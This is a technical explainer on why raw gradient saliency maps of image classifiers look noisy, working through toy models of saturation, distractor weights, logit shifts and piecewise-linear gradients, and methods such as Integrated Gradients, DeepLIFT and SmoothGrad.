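# Why raw gradient saliency maps are noisy and diffuse for image classifiers

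## What a gradient map is, and what it shows for a picture of an owl

A gradient saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by how strongly a tiny change in that pixel would change a classifier's score for a given class. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of an image a trained network responds to, for instance whether a bird classifier responds to the bird or to the branch under it. The maps come from attribution methods, which assign every input pixel a number for its part in the output. The simplest of these methods displays the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, with no processing beyond colouring. Researchers call the result a vanilla gradient map, a raw saliency map or simply a gradient map.

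A gradient map is easy to define and takes little compute, but it is unpleasant to look at. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) described raw maps as visually noisy, and their match with the regions a person would pick out as "rough at best". The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still warns that they tend to be noisy, and the research paper *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) adds that they look cluttered. For a photograph of an owl, the typical map shows speckle over the whole frame, perhaps somewhat denser around the bird, rather than the glowing owl one would expect.

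### From pixels to an owl score

A colour photograph is given to the classifier as a block of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a fixed formula that turns these numbers into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A network trained on the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, produces 1,000 logits, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted class. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

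In the convolutional networks covered by *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021), the formula is a stack of simple layers. A convolution layer slides a small grid of weights over the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds the products. A ReLU, the function max(0, z), then keeps positive results and sets negative ones to zero. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. After several rounds of this, fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, combine the remaining values into the logits. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so only the image varies.

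The derivative of the owl logit with respect to one of the 150,528 inputs is the rate at which the logit changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all these derivatives in one backward pass, by applying the chain rule from the logit back to the pixels. Estimating them by nudging each input in turn would mean running the network again 150,528 times.

A toy network with three grey pixels, a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4, illustrates the backward sweep. One hidden unit computes ReLU(2a − b) = ReLU(0.8) = 0.8, and a second computes ReLU(b − 3c) = ReLU(−1.0) = 0. The owl logit is three times the first unit plus five times the second, or 2.4. The derivative of the logit with respect to the first unit is therefore 3. That unit's input is positive, so its ReLU passes the 3 back unchanged. Multiplying by the weights 2 and −1 gives a derivative of 6 for pixel a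 and −3 for pixel b. The second unit's input is negative, so its ReLU blocks the factor of 5, and pixel c, which feeds only that unit, gets a derivative of zero. As a check, raising a from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the logit from 2.40 to 2.46, which is six times the change in a.

A real network follows the same rules on a larger scale. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) give them for each type of layer in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. At a convolution, the backward pass applies the same grid of weights, flipped. At a ReLU, it lets the derivative through only where the forward input was positive. At a max-pooling layer, it sends the whole derivative to the position that held the maximum. The photograph determines which ReLUs let the derivative through and which positions held the maximum, so the resulting derivatives are specific to that photograph. Training uses the same backward pass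 to adjust the weights but, as Ayyar and colleagues note, stops before the pixels because the input isn't being adjusted. A gradient map only requires continuing the pass to the pixels.

Derivatives were used to explain classifiers before deep networks came to dominate image classification. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed the gradient of the class probability as an "explanation vector" for any classifier. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. In one example, which used 150 iris flowers with four measurements each, an explanation had four entries, each for a named feature such as petal length. For an image classifier, the gradient has 150,528 entries. A single entry, such as the one for the green value in row 80, column 131, means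 nothing to people by itself, so they have to judge the whole gradient as a picture.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks trained on ImageNet and took the derivative of the logit instead of the probability. Their reason, which they gave for a related technique in the same paper, was that a class probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. The derivative of the owl probability equals that probability times the difference between the derivative of the owl logit and the probability-weighted average of the derivatives of all 1,000 logits. Every other class therefore affects the map. When the network is almost certain of the owl, the average is nearly equal to the owl logit's derivative, so the difference shrinks towards zero. The logit has neither problem and remains the usual choice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a recent survey by Sarpong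 and Commey (2026), also takes it as the quantity to explain.

The 2013 argument for expecting these derivatives to pick out the owl starts from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given photograph, and the derivatives are the weights of that function. Large derivatives mark the pixels that need to change least to move the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie where the object is. This is a natural guess, but nothing in the chain rule ties sensitivity to objects.

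They had some evidence for it. They entered the maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, where the task was to draw a box around the object, and got a top-5 error (the error rate with five guesses allowed) of 46.4%. The winner reached 29.9%, but had trained on object locations, which the gradient method did not use. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are. But the procedure also relied heavily on the photograph's colours. It took the brightest 5% of pixels in the map as samples of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background's, then used a colour segmentation algorithm to fill in the object's shape from the photograph. The maps in the paper are also averages over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, which probably makes them smoother than a single gradient map would be.

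### From derivatives to a picture

Backpropagation produces positive and negative numbers that vary widely in size, and turning them into an image requires several choices. For example, a pixel on the owl's eye might have derivatives of +0.004 for red, −0.010 for green and +0.001 for blue.

Most methods for drawing the map start by taking the absolute value of each derivative. Smilkov and colleagues found that this gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, and they offer a plausible reason. A dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have derivatives of opposite sign. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. Dropping the sign can also add speckle to the map. If two neighbouring pixels have derivatives of +0.010 and −0.010, their effects cancel when both brighten by the same amount, yet the map shows two equally bright dots.

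The next step combines each pixel's three colour values into one, which leaves 224 × 224 = 50,176 numbers. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest magnitude, which gives the eye pixel 0.010. The SmoothGrad code, as *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) describes it, adds the absolute values, which gives 0.015. A plain average that keeps the signs gives −0.0017, so the pixel nearly disappears from the map. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) warn in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* that this choice can change the meaning of a map. There is no settled convention, so Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tried ten ways of merging the colours in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

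Next comes the cap. A few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that the largest values are noisy and often outliers, which makes the maximum a poor yardstick. Say the largest value in the owl map is 0.200 and the 99th percentile is 0.020. If the brightest pixel sets the scale, the eye pixel appears at 5% of full brightness. If everything above the 99th percentile counts as 0.020, about 500 pixels share the top brightness and the eye appears at 50%. Smilkov and colleagues recommend this cap because maps without it may come out almost entirely black. But it also makes every faint pixel in the background ten times brighter. The same derivatives can look like a few sparks on black or like snow over the whole frame, and part of the diffuse look of published maps comes from this step. (Recipes differ here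 too: *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) sums over the colours and caps both ends, at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles.)

Finally, dividing the values by the largest one scales them to run from 0 to 1. Every map therefore uses the full range of brightness, even when its derivatives are small because the owl logit barely responds to the photograph. Tětková and colleagues instead use one 99th percentile for a whole set of maps, which makes them comparable by eye.

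Some methods also multiply the derivatives by the photograph's pixel values. The result looks sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues caution that the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the image can produce an edge in the map where the derivatives have none. A pixel coded as zero also always gets a value of zero in the map, whatever its derivative. A gradient map, strictly defined, omits this multiplication. The steps used to display it can make speckle more or less visible, but they cannot move gradient from the owl to the leaves behind it.

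### The owl, and three separate faults

In this illustration, whose numbers are all invented, an ordinarily trained network correctly labels a photograph of an owl on a branch with foliage behind it. The gradient map has bright specks everywhere. They are slightly denser where the owl sits, but the owl's face isn't visible in the map.

People who call such a map noisy may mean any of three faults, which need not have the same cause. Speckle means that neighbouring pixels differ sharply in the map although they hardly differ in the photograph. Spread means that much of the total gradient lies outside the owl. Misplacement means that the brightest pixels are not on the parts a person would name, such as the face or the outline. One fault can change without another. Shuffling the map's pixels at random within the owl removes any trace of a face but leaves the spread unchanged. Blurring the map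 slightly reduces the speckle but hardly changes the spread.

Spread is the easiest to measure. Suppose the owl covers 30% of the image and receives 45% of the total absolute gradient. The owl then gets 45/30 = 1.5 times the average gradient per pixel and the background gets 55/70 = 0.79 times, so the owl is on average 1.9 times as bright as the background. Yet 55% of the total gradient lies outside the owl. Both figures are correct, so the same map can be defended or criticized depending on which one is quoted.

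Speckle makes the owl harder to see in the map than the averages suggest. If brightness varies independently from pixel to pixel and follows an exponential distribution (many dim pixels, a few very bright ones), with a mean 1.9 times as high on the owl as on the background, then a random background pixel is brighter than a random owl pixel about a third of the time. But the average over a block of five by five pixels is almost always higher on the owl, so the owl is still present in the map.

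*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured this spread, though not for owls specifically. It computed maps for VGG-16, a widely used network, on 500 ImageNet photographs in which the object filled at most half the frame. The box around the object contained 41.3% of the gradient map's total. That figure means little without the average size of the boxes, which the paper does not report. If the boxes covered 30% of the image, the gradient would be about 1.6 times as dense inside as outside; if they covered 41%, a uniform grey map would do about as well. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image, produces maps that look cleaner but scored 42.4% on the same test, so a cleaner look does not necessarily mean less spread.

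Arras and colleagues had firmer ground truth because they used computer-rendered scenes of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. Their network answered questions such as what material the small cyan sphere has, so they knew which object mattered. On average, 49% of the gradient's total fell on that object. This figure is on the high side because they chose the rule for merging colour channels that scored best, and the best-scoring rules square the derivatives, which gives extra weight to pixels with large derivatives. Even when they counted every object in the scene as correct, the average was at most 73%, so at least a quarter of the total fell on bare grey surface, which by construction had no bearing on the answer.

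Misplacement is harder to measure. The common test, the pointing game, checks whether the brightest pixel falls inside the object's box, but Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image does well, because photographers put things there. The test also gives the same score whether the brightest pixel is on an owl's face or its tail. To separate those cases, someone has to decide which parts should be bright, and Tětková and colleagues found this difficult even for diseased barley grains, where an expert may say that the whole grain looks unhealthy.

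Ordinary photographs have scenery behind the subject instead of plain grey, and a classifier may rely on it. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that good classifiers miss a cow on a beach and detect a herd of sheep on empty green hills. If the owls in the training photographs mostly sat in trees, gradient on the foliage could correctly show what raises the owl logit. Such a map would be faithful, meaning that it shows what the network responds to, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. Smilkov and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, or that the raw gradient might be a poor stand-in for importance. According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), it was still uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. The owl map may look wrong for any of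 three reasons: the gradient may be the wrong measure of what matters to the score, the network may really respond to pixels scattered across the frame, or the expectation that the owl should light up may be mistaken.

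## Three small models worked by hand: a large derivative is not a large contribution

It is easiest to check whether the gradient is a good measure of what matters to a score in a model with two or three pixels, because a reader can work out every derivative on paper. In each of the three models below, the derivatives are correct but the saliency map is still misleading. These models prove that an effect can happen, but finding out how much of the speckle in a real network's map comes from it takes measurements on real networks.

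A pixel's derivative is the rate at which the score changes with that pixel, not the amount the pixel contributes to the score. In a linear model, the derivative is the pixel's weight, and the contribution is the weight times the pixel's value. A dim pixel with weight 6 and value 0.01 adds 0.06 to the score, and a bright pixel with weight 1 and value 0.9 adds 0.9. The gradient map shows the dim pixel as six times brighter, although it contributes a fifteenth as much. Smilkov and colleagues give this as the reason for multiplying the gradient by the image, a method known as gradient times input. In a model with a ReLU, this product isn't always equal to the contribution either.

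### Saturation: a clear owl goes dark

Let x1 and x2 be two pixels on the owl, both cues for the class, and let b be a pixel in the leaves. The owl score is

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.01b.

The score rises as the cues brighten until they add up to 1, then stays constant. In this saturated range, a small change in the cues doesn't change the score, even though the cues matter to it.

In a photograph with x1 = x2 = 1 and b = 0.5, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so the score is 1.005. The derivatives are 0 for each cue and 0.01 for the leaf. When the saliency map is scaled to its maximum, the leaf pixel has full brightness and the owl is black. Yet setting both cues to zero would lower the score from 1.005 to 0.005, while setting the leaf to zero would lower it by only 0.005.

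In a fainter photograph with x1 = x2 = 0.4 and the same leaf, the ReLU receives 0.2, the score is 0.805, and the derivatives are 1, 1 and 0.01. The map now shows the cues at full brightness and the leaf at 1% of that. Across the two photographs, the map highlights the owl only when the evidence for it is weak.

The zero derivative is correct, because brightening a cue in the clear photograph does not change the score. Blacking out one cue does not change it either, because the other is enough to keep it at 1.005. A method that covered one pixel at a time would therefore also give each cue a zero. The owl's importance shows only when both cues change together by a large amount.

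Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-pixel version, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero. This violates an axiom they call sensitivity, which requires that if an input differs from a reference input in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution. They write that in practice the violation makes gradients focus on irrelevant features.

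Saturation misplaces and spreads the gradient, but it doesn't create speckle. In the clear photograph, all of the gradient lies on the leaf, compared with 0.5% in the faint one. If the model had a thousand leaf pixels with small, unequal weights, the map of the clear photograph would show speckle around a black owl. The unequal weights would cause the speckle, and saturation would only remove the bright owl that had made it look dim. This fits a complaint in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, which accepts that saturation explains why informative pixels go missing but objects that researchers had built methods on this explanation without rigorously verifying that saturation makes maps noisy.

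### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

If the score is flat at the photograph, one remedy is to look at the slope elsewhere. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and fades in the photograph x along a straight line. At each point on the way it computes the gradient. The attribution of pixel i is the average of its derivatives along the line, times the pixel's total change:

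IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In practice, a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 values of α. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

In the saturated photograph, both cues equal α along the path. The ReLU's input is 1 − 2α, which is positive for the first half, so each cue's derivative is 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The derivative averages 0.5 and each cue changes by 1, so each cue gets 0.5. The leaf gets 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The three add up to 1.005, which equals the difference between the scores of the photograph and the black image.

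DeepLIFT gets the same answer by comparing the network's internal values at the photograph with those at a reference input and sending the differences backwards instead of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues describe these differences as "discrete gradients", whose large steps jump over the flat region. Between the black image and the photograph, the input of the ReLU falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output falls by 1, from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's basic rule therefore uses a slope of 0.5 instead of the derivative of 0 at the photograph, and each cue again gets 0.5.

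Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT can disagree in larger networks. The formulas ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1 − ReLU(y)) and ReLU(ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(y)) give the same output for every input. At x = 3 and y = 1, with zeros as the reference, both give 1. Integrated Gradients assigns 1.5 to x and −0.5 to y in both cases, since it only uses derivatives of the whole function. DeepLIFT assigns 1.5 and −0.5 for the first formula, but 2 and −1 for the second. Sundararajan and colleagues count this against DeepLIFT because a function's explanation should not depend on how the function is written.

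Gradient times input does not solve saturation, because a derivative of zero times a pixel value of 1 is still zero. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* nevertheless lists it among the methods intended to solve the problem. The table gives the results for the clear photograph.

| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, black baseline | Integrated Gradients, mid-grey baseline |
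|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl cue x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Owl cue x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaf b | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the baseline. If every pixel starts at 0.5, the cues already add up to 1, so the score stays flat along the whole path and the map is blank. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on language models, builds a similar case from ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2), which is flat around the origin, and treats the zeros from both methods as failures. That seems harsh on Integrated Gradients, since the score is the same at both ends of the path and there is no difference to divide among the inputs. But someone still has to choose the baseline. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects to both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT because they depend on one, and Sarpong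 and Commey argue that every additive attribution method needs a reference, stated or not.

The outputs of real classifiers also flatten out along this kind of path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, faded 2,500 ImageNet photographs in from a blank baseline and recorded the logit of the labelled class. In Inception-v3, the logit had on average made 90% of its rise when the photograph was 28% of the way in. The figure was 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. A gradient map uses the derivatives at 100%, which is usually well inside the flat stretch.

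Unlike in the toy model's flat stretch, the derivatives here do not vanish. Miglani and colleagues found that the gradient remains well above zero while the logit hardly moves, which is only possible if the effects of different pixels cancel along the path. Suppose the toy score has an extra term 5p − 5q, where p and q are neighbouring leaf pixels, both with value 0.6. As the photograph fades in, p and q brighten together and the extra term stays at zero. But their derivatives are 5 and −5, so Integrated Gradients gives +3 to p and −3 to q, compared with 0.5 for each owl cue. Completeness doesn't prevent this, because +3 and −3 sum to zero.

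This is why an answer to saturation does not remove speckle by itself. Integrated Gradients averages each pixel's derivatives along one line and never compares a pixel with its neighbours. None of the axioms behind the method concerns neighbours either. (The axioms have had their own troubles: *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that they single out one method.)

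Miglani and colleagues measured the flat part's effect by splitting the integral where the logit had made 90% of its rise. The flat part, which accounts for the last 10% of the rise, had about 2.5 times the total magnitude of the steep part in Inception-v3 and about 1.8 times in the other two networks. The full map also resembled the flat part more closely, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.88, against 0.63 for the steep part. Maps made from the steep part alone looked less noisy and were better at ranking pixels by their effect on the output. Saturated gradients therefore seem to account for some of the noise in Integrated Gradients maps. But even without the flat part, small random changes to the photograph altered the Inception-v3 maps by up to 53% of their size, only slightly less than the 57% for the full maps.

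Smilkov and colleagues compared the methods by eye on 200 images. They judged SmoothGrad consistently more coherent than Integrated Gradients or the raw gradient, and found that averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the image made its maps cleaner. They were judging their own method, but the improvement from averaging suggests that Integrated Gradients had not removed the speckle.

### A leaf pixel that the model subtracts

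A pair of opposite weights such as 5 and −5 may look like an accident of training, but a model can have a good reason for them. Suppose x1 is a pixel on the owl and x2 is a pixel on the leaves next to it. The owl adds an amount s to x1 only, and sunlight adds an amount d to both:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

The correct way to recover s is to compute x1 − x2. With s = 0.2 and d = 0.7, the pixels are 0.9 and 0.7 and the score is 0.2. If a cloud lowers d to 0.1, the pixels fall to 0.3 and 0.1, but the score is still 0.2. If the model used x1 alone, its score would drop from 0.9 to 0.3 even though the owl had not changed.

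The derivatives are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so in a map of absolute values the leaf is exactly as bright as the owl. The leaf contains no information about owls, but the model needs it to subtract the sunlight.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, introduced this example for brain recordings, with a heartbeat in place of the sunlight. They warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. In their second example, the channel without any signal gets the larger weight. The two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 in channel 1 and zero in channel 2. The noise has variance 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. Each unit of noise in channel 2 therefore tends to come with −0.30/0.15 = −2 units in channel 1, and adding twice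 channel 2 to channel 1 cancels as much of that noise as possible. The noise variance falls from 1.02 to 0.42, while the distance between the classes stays the same. The best linear classifier therefore gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Channel 2 would be brightest in a gradient map, though its correlation with the class label is only 0.04.

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies the argument to image classifiers. It distinguishes the filter, the weights that extract the signal, from the pattern, the direction in which the data change when the signal changes. For the owl and leaf pixels, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). The filter must give zero for the distractor, so the distractor largely determines its direction. If the leaf receives only half as much sunlight as the owl, the distractor's direction becomes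 (1, 0.5) and the filter has to become (1, −2), so the leaf gets brighter in the map as it receives less sunlight.

The other methods do not help much here. Gradient times input gives 0.9 and −0.7, so the sunlight stays in the map even though it cancels in the score. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the same two numbers because the model is linear. SmoothGrad doesn't change the gradient map, since every noisy copy has the same derivatives. Kindermans and colleagues list Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad among the methods that fail on this example. Integrated Gradients would succeed if its baseline were the same sunlit scene without the owl. Then x1 would change from 0.7 to 0.9 and x2 would stay the same, giving attributions of 0.2 and 0. But someone who already had that picture would have little need for the map. Kindermans and colleagues instead estimate the pattern from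 many examples, dividing the covariance of each pixel with the output by the variance of the output. This gives (1, 0) here, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

Distractors cause spread and misplacement, and can also cause speckle when neighbouring background pixels need unequal weights. The map is still faithful, because the model does respond to the leaf, and changing x2 by 0.1 moves the score by 0.1. The map misleads only someone who takes a bright pixel to mark the location of evidence for the owl.

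How far real networks resemble this model depends on the kind of noise in their data. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, no choice of weights can subtract it, and the smallest weights that recover the signal correctly point along the signal. Kindermans and colleagues tested this on VGG-16 by using each neuron's filter as an estimate of the signal. They removed the estimated signal from the neuron's input and checked how well the remainder predicted the neuron's output. In the first layer, the filters captured some of the signal. In the higher layers, they did little better than random directions, while patterns learned from data did much better. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the network works largely in the distractor regime.

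*Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018) objects that this measure can reward a bad estimate. It only checks whether signal remains after subtracting the estimate, so an estimate that contains the whole signal plus a large multiple of the noise gets a perfect score. This weakens the case for the learned patterns but doesn't strengthen the case for the filters, which scored badly even on this easy test. Kindermans and colleagues also replaced 9 × 9 patches of the photograph with their mean colour, starting with the patches each method ranked highest, and measured how fast the predicted class lost probability. A version of the patterns that treats active and inactive ReLUs separately did best by a wide margin, but the simple covariance pattern, which solves the toy model perfectly, did worse than the filters. A method that works for two pixels and one linear unit evidently doesn't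 carry over unchanged to a deep network.

### The same term added to every logit

Saturation and distractors concern how the owl logit depends on the pixels, but the logit itself is also partly arbitrary. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit changes no prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that this amount can be a function of the image, g(x). Adding g(x) adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient and leaves every probability unchanged.

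Suppose u is a pixel on the owl's face and v is a pixel in the leaves, and the model has an owl logit of 4u and a squirrel logit of 0. At u = 0.5 and v = 0.6, the logits are 2 and 0, which gives the owl a probability of 0.881. Adding 5v to both logits raises them to 5 and 3 but leaves the probability at 0.881. The gradient of the owl logit with respect to (u, v) changes from (4, 0) to (4, 5), so the leaf pixel becomes the brightest in the saliency map.

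The function g can depend on more than one leaf. If g is a sum of all the background pixels with random weights, the owl map fills with speckle. If the weights of g form a picture of a teapot, a teapot appears in the map of every class. The shift can therefore produce all three faults (speckle, spread and misplacement) without changing the classifier's decision on any photograph. It also leaves the usual training loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on the probabilities.

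The gradient of the log-probability avoids the problem. It equals the gradient of the probability divided by the probability itself, which leaves

∇log p(owl) = ∇z(owl) − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ,

where z stands for a logit and the sum runs over all classes j. Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the second, because the probabilities sum to 1, and the two cancel. In the example the leaf's derivative is 5 − (0.881 × 5 + 0.119 × 5) = 0. The face gets 4 − 0.881 × 4 = 0.48, since its pixel affects only the owl logit.

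That 0.48 is 4 × (1 − 0.881), and the factor 1 − p shrinks as the owl's probability p rises. At u = 1, p is 0.982 and the face's derivative is 0.07. At a probability of 0.9999, the derivative would be 0.0004. In exact arithmetic this does not change the scaled map, because every pixel has the same factor and dividing by the maximum removes it. In a trained network it may matter. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that for confident predictions the gradient of the loss (the negative log-probability) is so close to zero that random variation from training could easily dominate it. They add that a tiny ripple in the loss can also greatly distort its gradient. A sine wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but a derivative by up to 10.

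Another drawback is that the other classes affect the map, as they do with the plain probability. If the only other likely class is hawk, and feathers raise both logits equally, the feathers nearly disappear from the map. The shared term g might be meaningless speckle or evidence that there is a bird in the picture, and we can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

The algebra does not show whether ordinary training produces a troublesome g. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that two training runs could yield networks with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately altered a pretrained VGG-19 to produce such a difference. Afterward, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while those based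 on probabilities did not change. These were coarse heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, not pixel gradients, but the same algebra applies. Neither paper shows that the effect is large in an unaltered network. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), by contrast, found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities.

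Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that logit gradients have any recognisable structure, since they could look like anything. They propose reading the owl logit as a measure, up to a constant, of how typical an image is among pictures of owls. Its gradient then shows which changes would make the photograph more typical, and the map should look clearer the better this measure matches real images. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer network that reached 78.0% accuracy. Extra training to improve the match gave clearer gradient maps but lowered accuracy to 72.2%. Extra training to worsen the match gave the noisiest maps of all, but accuracy fell less, to 74.9%.

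## The gazelle experiment: derivatives that change between near-identical images

In the toy models above, the derivatives stay the same over wide ranges of pixel values, and the map misleads because even a correct derivative is the wrong thing to look at. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that in real networks the derivatives might also change so quickly with small changes to the image that their values at any single photograph mean little. If so, a copy of the photograph with invisible changes would produce a map with different speckle.

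### One pixel on a short path

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" uses a gazelle photograph, given to Inception-v3, as its example of a noisy map. To look for the cause of such noise, the researchers chose an image x and one pixel in it, then drew a random change for every value in the image, together called ε, from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical change is about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. They moved in a straight line from x to x + ε and computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to the chosen pixel's red, green and blue values along the way.

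A person can't tell the first image from the last, and the network classified every image on the path correctly, but the three derivatives changed greatly. Smilkov and colleagues plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest one in the map to check that the changes were big enough to matter.

The experiment covers one pixel, one image and one random direction, so it shows that such changes happen but not how common they are. The curves are scaled by the largest derivative, which also changes along the path, so some of their movement may come from the scaling. Broader measurements by Miglani and colleagues, described earlier, agree with this result, since small random changes to the photograph also altered Inception-v3's Integrated Gradients maps considerably.

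### A score that is linear in pieces

As long as no ReLU in the network switches between passing and blocking its input, the logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the gradient map doesn't change. When a ReLU's input crosses zero, the paths through that unit are added to or removed from the sum, and the derivatives jump. The same happens in a max-pooling layer when a different position becomes the maximum. The logit doesn't jump, because a ReLU's output is zero when it switches. A classifier can therefore give almost the same score to two images whose gradient maps differ greatly. Smilkov and colleagues add that typical training gives no reason to expect the derivatives to vary smoothly.

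The pieces can be very small in a deep network. Take one pixel x between 0 and 1 and the function

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It has two pieces, with slopes of 2 and −2. Feeding its output into a second copy of g gives four pieces with slopes of 4 and −4, since the second copy goes up and down once while the first rises and once more while it falls. Ten copies in a row use only 20 ReLUs but make a zigzag of 1,024 pieces, each about 0.001 wide, with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. Twenty ReLUs side by side in one layer could make at most 21 pieces.

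Suppose the owl score is 3x plus a hundredth of this zigzag. The zigzag never adds more than 0.01 to the score, but the derivative alternates between 3 + 10.24 = 13.24 and 3 − 10.24 = −7.24, and moving x by 0.001 is enough to flip it. The 3 describes how the pixel affects the owl score over a visible range, but the derivative never equals 3.

This network is an extreme case built by hand. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) also notes that the number of jumps in the gradient can grow exponentially with depth in the worst case. The gazelle path suggests that trained networks have a milder version of this problem.

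### Averaging over noisy copies

If the derivatives at one image are unreliable, an average over nearby images may be better. SmoothGrad adds fresh noise to the photograph n times, computes a gradient map M for each copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + ε₁) + M(x + ε₂) + … + M(x + εₙ)].

The user chooses the standard deviation σ of the noise and the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues tried several noise levels on five gazelle photographs and recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still used 10% noise and 50 copies in 2025.

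With pixels between 0 and 1, this noise is ten to twenty times as large as in the gazelle experiment, which compared images that look the same. The method averages over images that differ by plainly visible grain. In the zigzag model, noise of 0.1 covers a few hundred pieces, so the rising and falling slopes nearly cancel and the average is close to 3.

The signed average also has an exact meaning. Define a blurred version of the network, whose score for an image is the average of the original network's scores over all noisy copies of it:

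f̃(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Here E stands for the average over the noise. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

∇f̃(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

As Sarpong and Commey point out, SmoothGrad with signs therefore estimates the ordinary gradient of the blurred network. A single ReLU shows the effect of blurring. Its slope normally jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. If the noise in that input has standard deviation σ, the blurred slope is 0.16 at one σ below zero, 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at one σ above. The blurring applies to the score as a function of the image. SmoothGrad never averages a pixel of the map with its neighbours, so the gradient of the blurred network can still be speckled.

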